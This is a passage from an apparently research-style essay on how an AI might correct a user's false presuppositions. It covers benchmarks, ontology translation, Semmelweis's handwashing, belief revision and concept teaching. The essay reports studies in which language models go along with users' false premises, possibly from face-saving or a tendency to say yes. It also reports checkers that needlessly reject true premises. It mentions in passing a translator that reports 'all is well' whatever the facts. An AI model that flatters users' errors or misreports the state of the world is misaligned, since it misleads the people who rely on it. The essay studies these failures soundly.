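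Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject whatever they can't verify. In effect, the checkers treat anything missing from a handful of passages as nonexistent, as CO-OP did with anything missing from its database. CO-OP checked presumptions only when a search had failed, whereas the modern systems check every presupposition of every question, so they have more chances to reject a true one. Even at Gemini's best rate, 76.3%, a question with three true presuppositions would have all three accepted only about 44% of the time (0.763³), if the errors are independent.

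The Cancer-Myth figures probably make the checkers look somewhat worse than they are. In one question, a pregnant woman's oncologist has strongly recommended ending the pregnancy to improve her chances of surviving breast cancer. Wang and colleagues recorded the presupposition as a general claim about what doctors recommend for breast cancer. The checker prompt they print includes this claim but not the original question. A careful doctor might well reject the general claim but accept that this woman's oncologist gave her that advice. Gemini still rejected nearly a quarter of the true items in Syn-QA², which doesn't have this problem.

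### What a needless correction costs

How much this matters depends on how often people ask questions with false presuppositions. Wang and colleagues labeled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that about 13% had one. They used this share to weight the two average scores, V_F for questions with false presuppositions and V_T for ordinary ones:

expected score = 0.13 × V_F + 0.87 × V_T

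Suppose Method A answers every question as asked and averages 2 on questions with false presuppositions and 5 on ordinary ones. Method B looks for mistakes and averages 5 on questions with false presuppositions and 4 on ordinary ones.

- Method A: 0.13 × 2 + 0.87 × 5 = 4.61
- Method B: 0.13 × 5 + 0.87 × 4 = 4.13

Method B is far better at correcting false presuppositions and only slightly worse at answering ordinary questions, but it is the worse assistant overall because ordinary questions are almost seven times as common as those with false presuppositions. On this measure, simply answering beat all the other methods that Wang and colleagues tried. For Gemini's scores on Cancer-Myth without passages, the formula gives about 4.63 for simply answering and 1.66 for giving a verdict first.

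The ranking is sensitive to the 13% estimate, though. With 100 questions, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%. If it were 25%, as in CREPE, Methods A and B would tie at 4.25. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may make more false presuppositions when they ask about medicine or law, where they know less. In a hospital where every doctor believes in miasma, the share could be much higher than 25%.

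The formula also gives equal weight to points lost on either kind of question. If points on false-presupposition questions counted a little more than twice as much, Method B would win. That weight seems reasonable for cancer patients, since a patient who wrongly believes her cancer can't be treated may never ask about treatment, while a needless correction usually just annoys people.

But needless corrections can do harm. Larson, in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, complains of models that keep asking whether there really was a diagnosis when the user wants to know what follows from it. The user then gets an answer to a different problem. Zhu and colleagues also found that prompting alone was not a reliable remedy. It led models to misjudge 41% of the Cancer-Myth questions that had no false presupposition, and lowered performance on other medical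 benchmarks by a relative 10%. The drop on the other benchmarks is more worrying, because they test whether the model gets the medicine right.

### Why models accept false presuppositions

When a model doesn't correct a false presupposition, the obvious explanation is that it lacks the relevant knowledge. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested this with German politics. They took four parties' positions on 38 issues from an official voting guide and asked models about each position directly, such as whether a party favors permanent border controls. They also asked loaded questions, such as whether voters had found out that the party opposes these controls, when it actually favors them.

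OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted the false presupposition in 41% of its answers to the loaded questions, rejected it in 38%, and was unclear in the rest. Mistral 7B accepted it in 64%. Lack of knowledge only partly explains these results. Even when GPT-4o had answered the matching direct questions correctly six times out of six, it rejected the false presupposition in all three attempts only 53% of the time.

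Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models imitate people's habit of saving face, or avoiding contradiction so as not to embarrass anyone. They note that GPT-4o got 90% of direct questions right when the answer was yes, but only 64% when it was no. Mistral showed an even larger gap, but Llama 3 8B showed almost none, so face-saving can't be the whole explanation. A tendency to say yes could also have a simpler cause than politeness. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) offer a related account of why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs, based on accommodation and epistemic vigilance (a listener's readiness to check what others say before believing it).

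Models object more readily when the presupposition is absurd. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, asked models about politicians giving speeches, teaching classes or performing magic at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o rejected 84% of these presuppositions, more than twice its rate for those about party positions. Llama rejected about 16% and Mistral about 2%. GPT-4o was also more likely to accept a false claim when it followed a verb like "resent", which takes for granted that the thing resented happened.

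Phrasing can also affect whether a model acknowledges that a user holds a false belief. Earlier work reported that even capable models were bad at this, but *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief and found that the weakness shrinks or disappears with some phrasings. An AI needs this ability to tell the superintendent what his theory is before telling him it is wrong.

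The two German studies tested models from 2024, so their rates are weak evidence about current systems. Neither study can show whether a model that rejects more false presuppositions has learned to tell them from true ones. Lachenmaier and colleagues did collect answers to loaded questions with true presuppositions, but didn't analyze them.

### Concepts the asker already has

The asker would easily understand nearly all the corrections these benchmarks call for. In (QA)², someone searches for where in Southampton the Titanic was built, and the correction is that it was built in Belfast. The person who asked about Anne Frank's son needs to hear that Goethe's mother was someone else. The false presuppositions come from swapping a name in Syn-QA² and from reversing a position in the party questions. Undoing the change gives the correction, so those two benchmarks can't contain a case like miasma.

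Cancer-Myth comes a little closer. In one question, someone mentions a nephew with retinoblastoma, a cancer of the eye, and asks about guide-dog breeders for children who lose their sight to it. If the mistaken assumption is that he will go blind, the family can understand "treatment may save his sight" without knowing how the treatment works. In a question from CREPE, someone asks how physicists "catch" subatomic particles to use in an accelerator. A good reply is that they don't catch them but can get protons by stripping the electrons from hydrogen, though someone who has never heard of a proton would first need to learn what one is.

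But the scoring wouldn't show whether the questioner understood the explanation. A 5 on Wang and colleagues' scale requires pointing out that the presupposition is false and giving a full, accurate explanation that agrees with the reference. They instruct the grader to ignore helpfulness, and nobody checks with the questioner. In the ward, a paragraph on streptococci and how they invade tissue could earn a 5 even if the superintendent couldn't understand it. He would learn much more from "Something too small to see is passing from patient to patient on your nurses' hands", but that answer might lose a point for what it leaves out.

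The benchmarks also depend on people who can recognize a false presupposition. When Wang and colleagues labeled the WildChat questions, they discarded any they couldn't judge, for example because they lacked the expertise. This was sensible, but the 13% therefore leaves out mistakes they couldn't assess, and they would have labeled any question whose mistake they shared as ordinary. If the superintendent's colleagues had labeled his request, they would have marked it as ordinary and given a 1 to an AI that questioned miasma.

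## What is lost when the correction is put in the user's own concepts

Suppose the AI has noticed that there is no miasma and wants to tell the superintendent tonight, with no time to teach him new concepts. It has to use concepts he already has. Only some of what it knows will fit into them, and he can't tell from the reply what the AI had to leave out.

### Translation as a function

One can picture translation as a function that maps each state of the world in the AI's ontology to a state in the superintendent's. Alignment researchers call a system that answers questions this way a direct translator. An AI could make up a function that sends every state to "all is well", so in a good translation, whatever the superintendent infers from the state the AI reports should be true of the state the AI started from.

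Putting the correction in the user's own concepts is easy when the user's concept is a coarse grouping of the AI's states. Suppose the AI tracks each patient's temperature to a tenth of a degree, while the superintendent only separates feverish patients from the rest. If he counts anyone above 38 °C as feverish, the AI can tell him exactly who is feverish. The translation loses the exact temperatures, but he never had a use for the tenths of a degree.

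No function meets the condition when the user's categories cut across the AI's. For the superintendent, the air is either foul and dangerous or sweet and safe, but the AI knows that stench and microbes can occur separately. Here are some made-up probabilities for his ward, where "contamination" means microbes that will reach the patients, and fever follows whenever there is contamination:

| | Contamination | No contamination |
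|---|---|---|
| Stench | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No stench | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If the ward is contaminated and smells foul, the AI can say "there is miasma", and what the user infers about the smell and the danger will be true. If the ward is neither contaminated nor foul-smelling, "there is no miasma" is equally accurate. But neither sentence is accurate when only one of the two conditions holds. If the ward is contaminated but doesn't smell, the user will wrongly infer that his patients are safe if the AI says "there is no miasma", and that the air is foul if it says "there is miasma". The AI will mislead him about either the smell or the danger in three cases out of ten, whatever rule it adopts for using the word.

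He believes in miasma because smell is a fair guide to danger. By the same numbers, a ward that stinks is contaminated with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and one that doesn't with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

### Fitting a new ontology to an old one

When no exact function exists, an AI might look for the best approximate one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to compute it for an AI whose own goal refers to things in an ontology it has since replaced. For example, an AI might have a goal about the movement of atoms and then learn quantum mechanics. Its utility function U covers only states of the old ontology O₀, so de Blanc looks for a map φ from the new ontology O₁ to O₀. The AI can then score a new state by translating it with φ and applying U. The map can send one new state to several old ones with different probabilities.

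De Blanc wants φ to depend on how the two models behave, not on how their states are labeled. If the models are nearly identical, φ should match their states nearly one to one. He therefore also defines a map back, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse, and chooses the two maps together so that each model can stand in for the other. The AI should be able to translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back with little error. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings.

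Let Tˣ be the table of probabilities with which action x moves a model from one state to another, and A the table of probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The AI chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. The two terms with A follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra matrix in each of them, and the sizes don't match.

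De Blanc tried this on a small example. An agent thinks it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program matched the ends to the ends, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle cell between the old second and third cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent's translated goal is still to stand at the right end, which seems correct.

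When De Blanc's agent translates in one direction and then back, the end cells of the corridor come back as themselves every time, the second and fourth about 72% of the time, and the middle cell only 28% of the time. His remark that the agent can nearly recover its original information therefore overstates the recovery of the middle cell, which the agent has just discovered and the old ontology has no place for. This loss does no harm here only because the goal concerns the right end, which translates perfectly.

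A person who received such a translation could easily misread it. An agent in the middle cell knows exactly where it is, and the even odds appear only because the old ontology has no middle cell. If the AI told the superintendent that an odorless, contaminated ward has "an even chance of miasma", he would take this for ordinary uncertainty, like not knowing whether a drain is blocked. He might try to resolve it by sending for someone with a better sense of smell.

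De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. He also expects the two models to resemble each other, because both describe the same reality. Such a resemblance is plausible for corridors of four and five cells but much less so for miasma and microbes.

### When a concept is guaranteed to translate

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when an agent can be sure, without knowing another agent's concepts, that one of its own will translate into them. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same probabilistic predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob may explain these observations with quite different latent variables, but each agent's latent has to account for everything that connects X₁ with X₂.

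Alice's latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas. Either portion is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one portion provide almost no information about those in the other.

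The theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Bob's latent accounts for everything that connects X₁ with X₂, so it must contain any information that can be read off from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. If Alice's latent is natural, it is such information by redundancy, so Bob's latent determines it. The "only if" holds because Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since it trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. He could also have used X₂, so her latent has to be a function of each.

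The result also holds approximately, with the error measured in bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same winner, and someone who has seen only that batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. The theorem guarantees that someone who thinks in terms of the coin's exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won, so almost nothing is lost in translating Carol's cruder concept.

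Miasma meets none of these requirements. Let the two observables be the smell of the ward and whether the patients have fever. The superintendent and the AI predict them differently, because he expects no fever without a stench and the AI gives that combination a probability of 0.2. Even if he kept careful records and came to agree with the AI about how often each combination occurs, the ward would have no exact natural latent. Such a latent would need to have the same value whether he worked it out from the smell alone or from the fever alone. Since every combination of smell and fever sometimes occurs, only a constant could pass this test, and a constant can't explain why stench and fever occur together with probability 0.4, when independence would give 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. An approximate latent doesn't help either. If "miasma" just means the smell, knowing who has fever removes only about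 an eighth of the uncertainty about it.

When the conditions fail, Alice loses the guarantee, but she may still be able to translate. Bob may happen to have a concept that determines hers, just as the superintendent and the AI both have the concept of a hand. Wentworth and Lorell point out that even with the guarantee, the agents still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

*Constituting What Counts* (2026) proposes that people settle which lasting things there are in a scene, and that the AI infer the events and processes that involve them. In the ward, the superintendent would identify the patients, nurses, hands and basins, and the AI would tell him what passes between them. The AI might say "The sickness is carried on the attendants' hands", which uses only his concepts and doesn't mention miasma.

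### What each reply does to the fever

To compare this sentence with the alternatives, suppose hands carry contamination to the patients in nine cases out of ten, and drinking water carries it in the other. Airing the ward removes only the stench. Washing removes all the contamination from hands, and boiling removes all of it from water. The superintendent does whatever makes sense given what the AI tells him.

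| The AI's reply | What he does | Risk of fever |
|---|---|---|
| "There is miasma" | Airs the ward | 0.60 |
| "There is none" | Nothing | 0.60 |
| "The sickness is carried on the attendants' hands" | Has the attendants wash | 0.06 |
| The full concept of microbes | Has them wash, and boils the water | 0 |

The ward is contaminated with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.60, and neither the first two replies nor any other answer about miasma would change this. "A little miasma", "probably miasma" or "miasma, but only by the door" would lead him to open more windows or fewer. If he learns about hands, only waterborne contamination remains, and the risk falls to 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06.

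Counting the bits lost in translation wrongly ranks "there is miasma" above the sentence about hands. Knowing whether the ward is contaminated provides about 0.97 bits of information. If the AI says "there is miasma" exactly when the ward is contaminated, the superintendent receives all 0.97 bits and opens a window. The sentence about hands prevents nine fevers out of ten, even though it doesn't tell him whether the ward is contaminated tonight.

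A better measure of the loss is how much worse things turn out when the user acts on the simplification than when he acts on the full explanation. By this measure, the replies about miasma lose 0.60 and the reply about hands loses 0.06. These figures depend on what he can do and what it costs him. If he thought removing a risk of 0.06 wasn't worth the cost of the coal to boil all that water, he wouldn't boil it even if he understood microbes, and the reply about hands would lose nothing. If the water carried half of the contamination, the same reply would leave a risk of 0.30.

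### Later questions that the simplification gets wrong

The superintendent will reason about other decisions from the sentence about hands. Often he will be right. He will see that a nurse who comes from another ward should wash before she starts, and that a surgeon's unwashed hands are as dangerous as a nurse's.

But suppose that everyone washes and a patient still catches the fever from the water. He thinks sickness is carried on hands, so he concludes that someone skipped the basin, looks for a nurse to punish, and leaves the well alone. He may also let a nurse with clean hands use the same sponge on one patient after another. He may not worry about a trace of sickness on one thumb, because a trace of dirt makes a thing only slightly dirty, and he has no reason to expect that a trace of sickness could multiply inside a patient.

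The AI can correct each of these mistakes with another sentence in the user's own words, such as "it is carried on sponges too", but each correction answers only the question that prompted it. If he had the concept of a living thing that multiplies in the body and dies in boiling water, he could have worked out most of these answers himself.

### Flowing water and moving crowds

Psychologists have found that the errors people make depend on which simplified picture they use. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, studied two common pictures of electricity. Some people imagine water flowing through pipes, with a battery as a raised tank and a resistor as a narrow stretch of pipe. Others imagine a crowd hurrying along a corridor, with a resistor as a gate.

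Thinking of electric current as flowing water makes batteries easier to understand, and thinking of it as a moving crowd makes resistors easier to understand. Two batteries connected in series (one after the other) drive twice the current of one, but two in parallel (side by side) drive the same current as one, just as stacking one water tank on another doubles the pressure while tanks at the same level add none. Two resistors in series halve the current, but two in parallel double it, just as two gates side by side let twice as many people through. People who think of water tend to see two resistors as two obstructions and expect less current in both arrangements, while people who think of a crowd have little to represent a battery.

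In the first experiment, Gentner and Gentner gave 36 high school and college students diagrams of the four combinations. The students marked whether the current and the voltage would be greater than, equal to or less than in a simple circuit with one battery and one resistor, and then reported which picture they had used for each problem. The analysis covered only the seven who had used flowing water throughout and understood how water behaves, and the eight who had used moving objects throughout. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did the reverse. This evidence is limited because more than half of the students are missing from the analysis, and the test statistic, F(1,13) = 4.53, falls just short of the usual 5% cutoff of 4.67, although the paper reports it as significant.

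The second experiment assigned the pictures, which is closer to what an AI does when it chooses an explanation. Eighteen students each read a page explaining electricity, seven in terms of a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker, six in terms of water driven by a pump, and five in terms of water from a reservoir. When they compared circuits, the mouse group gave an acceptable answer about the current through parallel resistors 93% of the time, against 63% for the two water groups combined. This scoring accepted "equal" as well as the correct answer, "greater". On a separate task that counted only "greater", the mouse group scored 71%, the pump group 50% and the reservoir group 40%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

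Gentner and Gentner expected the reservoir group to do best on parallel batteries, but it got the voltage right 40% of the time, against 64% for the mouse group and 33% for the pump group. This was probably because most of the reservoir group didn't know what two tanks side by side would do. When asked about the water itself, they answered only 35% of the questions correctly. An explanation in the user's own concepts also carries over his mistakes about those concepts, such as the superintendent's idea that whatever doesn't smell is clean.

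### Semmelweis and childbed fever

Doctors in Vienna had to act on a simplification much like the one about hands. In the 1840s the city's main hospital had two maternity clinics, one for training doctors and one for midwives. In 1846, 459 of 4,010 patients in the doctors' clinic died (11.4%), mostly of childbed fever, against 105 of 3,754 in the midwives' clinic. Ignaz Semmelweis, who was an assistant in the doctors' clinic at the time, gave these figures in his 1861 book *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever*, excerpted in the journal *Social Medicine* in 2008.

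In 1847 a colleague died after a student's knife cut his finger during an autopsy, and his body showed the same changes as the women's bodies. Semmelweis had no germ theory. He concluded that "cadaverous particles" had entered the man's blood, and that doctors who came from autopsies were bringing the same particles to their patients. Because hands still smelled after being washed with soap, he reasoned that soap didn't remove the particles. From mid-May, he had everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution on entering the labor room. The patients' death rate was 12.24% in May, 3.04% from June to December, and 1.27% in 1848, slightly below the rate in the midwives' clinic.

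Semmelweis's explanation led him into a mistake that same autumn. He believed the danger came from corpses, so he thought that hands washed in chlorine could not become dangerous again inside the labor room and that soap was enough between patients. In October the doctors began their rounds with a woman who had a discharging cancer of the uterus, then washed with soap and went on to the other patients. Eleven of the twelve women then in labor died. Semmelweis widened his theory to include decaying matter from living bodies and required chlorine washing after any such examination.

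Others spread Semmelweis's discovery, and their versions lost different parts of it. According to The New York Review of Books, a former student, Charles Routh, told a London medical society in 1848 that the cause was cadaveric matter on doctors' hands. The article *Ignaz Semmelweis* says that Semmelweis's friends failed to mention that living patients could also be a source, which gave his critics an excuse to ignore him. An 1852 journal notice, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, presented his work as proof that the disease passes from patient to patient by way of the attendants. A doctor who never did autopsies could conclude from Routh's version that he had nothing to wash off, and the notice could lead a doctor who had just left an autopsy, but had seen no cases of the fever, to the same conclusion.

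Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, infer from the monthly figures that Semmelweis's successor and opponent, Carl Braun, kept up the washing, though they couldn't rule out other influences on the death rate. From April 1849 to the end of 1853, under Braun, the clinic had 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's average rate. A return to the rate of 1846 would have meant about 2,208 more. The usual story, that Semmelweis's colleagues rejected the washing and the women went on dying, doesn't fit these figures.

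Braun rejected Semmelweis's reason for the washing. Semmelweis had come to define childbed fever as the fever that results from absorbing decaying animal matter, so it had only one cause by definition. Doctors of the time defined diseases by their symptoms or by the changes they found in the body, and they expected each disease to have many causes. Braun listed 30 for childbed fever, with infection from corpses as number 28. Jadraque and Carter say that to such readers the definition "verged on nonsense". Braun treated the washing as a sensible precaution against one of the 30 causes.

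Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) are more critical of Braun in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*. They think the clinic kept up the washing only half-heartedly, and they note that mortality reached 9.1% in 1854. Jadraque and Carter's figures end in 1853, so both accounts could be right.

Lynøe and colleagues also describe how the first critics reasoned. Professor Levy of Copenhagen objected that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails couldn't kill a patient. This was a fair objection to an ordinary poison, and Semmelweis couldn't answer it because he had no concept of something that multiplies. Levy and Johannes Klein, the head of the clinic, both attributed the fall in deaths to chance. Klein could point out that mortality had apparently been only 5.6% in the months before the washing began. That figure is probably wrong, because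 the table lists 912 births for February 1847 when the number was almost certainly 312. Correcting it raises the rate to 7.8%. The critics also had a motive to find fault, because if Semmelweis was right, doctors had been killing their patients for years.

Lynøe and colleagues suggest that doctors with a modern respect for evidence would have accepted the results if Semmelweis had presented the washing as a "black box procedure", without his hypothesis. Many doctors who rejected his theory did adopt the washing, which gives this some support. Joseph Lister later had quick success with an antiseptic spray aimed at the air above a wound, and one reason may be that it suited people who believed in miasma. But choosing an explanation because it will please the listener also steers him. A bare instruction to wash in chlorine on entering the labor room would also have failed in October 1847, and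 nobody who knew only the instruction could have worked out why.

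## Teaching the missing concept

Instead of translating, the AI could teach the superintendent what a microbe is. This would take much longer than telling him about hands, but the AI would not have to correct him separately about every sponge and well.

### Translating and learning a language

In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), Thomas Kuhn, the historian who argued that scientists on either side of a revolution partly fail to understand each other, distinguished translating a language from learning it. A translator knows both languages and replaces the text in one with equivalent text in the other. A historian reading an old chemistry book knows only her own language and has to work out what the strange words mean. If she succeeds, she has learned a new language, but she may still be unable to translate it into her own. Kuhn's everyday example is the French word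 "doux", which describes honey, wool, bland soup and a gentle slope. English speakers can learn to use it, though no single English word covers all these uses.

Kuhn also held that people have to learn some words together. A student can't master Newton's "force" first and his "mass" afterwards, because she learns both partly from the law that connects them. "Phlogiston" belonged to a similar group. Kuhn objected on these grounds to Kitcher's reading of Priestley, on which "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen in some sentences and to nothing in others. A modern chemist may learn from such a reading what Priestley was talking about. But if a translator used a different phrase each time, readers couldn't see why Priestley thought his claims supported one another.

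The superintendent would likewise need to learn "microbe", "infection" and a new sense of "clean" together, because an infection is microbes multiplying in the body and clean hands are hands that carry no dangerous microbes. Kuhn called this kind of failure local. The rest of the superintendent's vocabulary still works, so the AI can use it to teach him these words.

### Could a concept be beyond teaching?

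Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a way of thinking wholly untranslatable into ours makes no sense. Philosophers who believe in such schemes usually say that they organize the world or fit the evidence. Davidson answers the first claim by pointing out that nobody can organize a closet without arranging the shoes and shirts in it. If an alien language sorts things we can recognize, we can translate at least some of it.

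If the scheme only has to fit all the evidence, then it only has to be true, and a wholly alien scheme would be true but untranslatable. Davidson thinks we have no idea what that would mean. Our best account of truth, Alfred Tarski's, gives a foreign sentence's truth conditions in our own language, so "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. For a language we can't translate, we have nothing to write after "if and only if".

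Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. We could translate much of what they said, but they could never understand general relativity, even though it is true. If one of them argued that nothing lies beyond their understanding, he would be wrong, and we may be in the same position relative to some cleverer being. A person could therefore be permanently unable to grasp a concept. But the people Nagel imagines share much of their language with us, so they aren't an example of a completely alien conceptual scheme.

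Davidson was also suspicious of partial differences between schemes, because we can't always tell a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. A friend with good eyesight might call a passing ketch a yawl, which is a similar boat with its rear mast further back. He may be wrong about the boat, or he may use the word differently. When the superintendent calls a nurse's odorless hands clean, the AI could say that he is wrong about her hands or that he means something else by "clean", but he needs much the same lesson either way.

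So Davidson's argument, if it works, rules out an AI that knows a great deal and shares no concepts with us, but not one that shares most of our concepts and has some we lack. Even a machine that learned without people can be like this. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. Yet in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues accurately predicted many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network.

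### What a new concept does to old beliefs

Suppose the superintendent now understands what a microbe is. The usual Bayesian rule doesn't determine how confident he should still be in miasma, because it redistributes probability among possibilities a person already has. When someone rules out one possibility, he scales up the others in proportion.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed running this backwards in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). When someone discovers a new possibility, he takes probability away from the old ones in proportion. For any two old events A and B that he thought possible,

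P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

The idea behind the rule is that someone who would rather bet on A than on B shouldn't change his mind merely because he has thought of C. This is often sensible. Say a doctor thinks a patient broke his leg by falling downstairs (two chances in three) or off a horse (one in three). The doctor then hears that people have started riding velocipedes, and gives a fall from one of those a 10% chance. He should presumably end up with 60% for the stairs and 30% for the horse, still two to one.

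It goes wrong in the ward because the new concept undermines the old one. Let M be the claim that something in foul air causes the fever, and N the claim that nothing in the air does. In an example with made-up numbers, the superintendent starts out thinking M and N equally likely, then notices that the fever occurs only in the foul-smelling wards. He gives this pattern a probability of 0.8 if M is true, but only 0.1 if N is true, because then the only explanation he can think of is coincidence. The odds on M become 0.8 to 0.1, or 8 to 1, so he is 89% confident in miasma.

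Then the AI explains microbes. Hands also get dirtiest and patients lie closest together in filthy, crowded wards, so microbes could produce the same pattern without anything in the air. He now thinks the pattern has a probability of 0.6 if N is true. The odds fall to 4 to 3, and his confidence in miasma falls to 57%, although he has observed nothing new in the ward. Reverse Bayesianism would have kept the odds at 8 to 1, because M and N are both old claims.

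Applying the rule only to the even odds he started with doesn't save it either. "The pattern occurs and N is true" and "the pattern doesn't occur and N is true" are also old possibilities, and the ratio between them has gone from 1:9 to 6:4.

The difference affects what he concludes from later evidence. Suppose everyone washes, the ward smells as bad as ever, and the fever falls. If he gives this a probability of 0.05 under M and 0.8 under N, his confidence in miasma drops from 57% to about 8%. If he had kept the odds at 8 to 1, the same result would have left it at 33%.

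Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson give a more everyday counterexample in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021). Your partner says she is working late, but you see her go into your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Somebody then points out that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. This hadn't occurred to you, and it should make an affair less likely relative to friendship. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the rule is compelling only under the assumptions its defenders make. They also conclude that no general rule of this conservative kind exists, because a growth in awareness makes it unclear which of a person's commitments are old and which are new.

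I think they are right, so the AI would have to do more than add "microbe" to what the superintendent already believes. It would have to go back with him over the evidence that convinced him of miasma, and ask how well each piece supports it now that he knows of another explanation.

### Putting a thing in the wrong category

Michelene Chi argues, in *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes* (2005) and earlier work, that some false ideas survive good teaching because learners have put the thing they are studying in the wrong basic category. Students tend to treat heat, light and electric current as substances. A substance can sit in a container and run out, so they expect a battery to hold electricity and a bulb to use it up. But a current is a process, in which charged particles all along the wire move at once. If a teacher corrects only the belief about the bulb, the student will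 still think of current as a substance and will make other mistakes as a result.

This fits the history of childbed fever fairly well. Levy's objection about the matter under a doctor's fingernails makes sense if that matter is a substance, since a speck of a substance does not grow. The superintendent's mistake may be easier to fix than the physics student's, because in Chi's scheme substances and living things are both kinds of matter, while a process belongs to a separate tree. The superintendent also already has the category he needs, since he knows about lice and mold.

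Chi's account suggests teaching the category before the topic. Slotta and Chi (2006) tried this in *Helping Students Understand Challenging Topics in Science Through Ontology Training*. One group of undergraduates worked through a computer module about emergent processes, in which a pattern arises from many small interactions with nothing directing it. A control group did a computer task that did not teach categories. Both groups then studied the same text on electricity, explained it aloud and solved circuit problems that needed no calculation. The trained group understood current more deeply. The experiment was small and covered only one topic, so its support for the method is encouraging, but it is rather weak evidence that categories alone explain the misunderstanding.

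Gupta, Hammer and Redish (2010) doubt that they are. In *The Case for Dynamic Models of Learners' Ontologies in Physics*, they point out that physicists talk about heat flowing into a room as if it were a substance, and that both experts and beginners switch between categories to suit the problem. On this view, a teacher shouldn't try to eliminate the substance picture, because the student will need it again. The superintendent could likewise keep thinking of contamination as dirt when he organizes the laundry, as long as he stops thinking of it that way when he asks how much contamination is dangerous.

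A simpler method, the refutation text, has much more evidence behind it. A refutation text states a common misconception, says that it is wrong, and explains the correct view. For the superintendent it might begin: "Many doctors believe that fever comes from the smell of decay. It does not. It comes from living things too small to see, which grow inside the patient." *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) pooled 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants and found that readers of refutation texts did better than people who learned in other ways by 0.41 standard deviations (Hedges' g). If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text would score higher than about 66% of the comparison group.

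That is a useful gain for a few extra sentences, but it is an average across topics, and many misconceptions can be corrected without teaching a new category. It does not mean the superintendent has a 66% chance of giving up miasma.

### Chess concepts for grandmasters

All of these lessons rely on a teacher who can already put the concept into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that nobody had words for and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

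AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with lines it considered and rejected. Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the activity in one layer of its network, t moves into the preferred and rejected lines. They defined a concept as a vector v in the same space, and looked for the one that solves

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

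The preferred plan must score at least as high as the rejected one all the way along. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the sum of the absolute entries (‖v‖₁) small forces v to be simple. (As printed, v = 0 would satisfy this, so presumably they require some margin.)

Most vectors found this way are useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if the earlier version learned more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only vectors that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder and left fewer than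 2% of the original set.

The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred play for those puzzles, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a label or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
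|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
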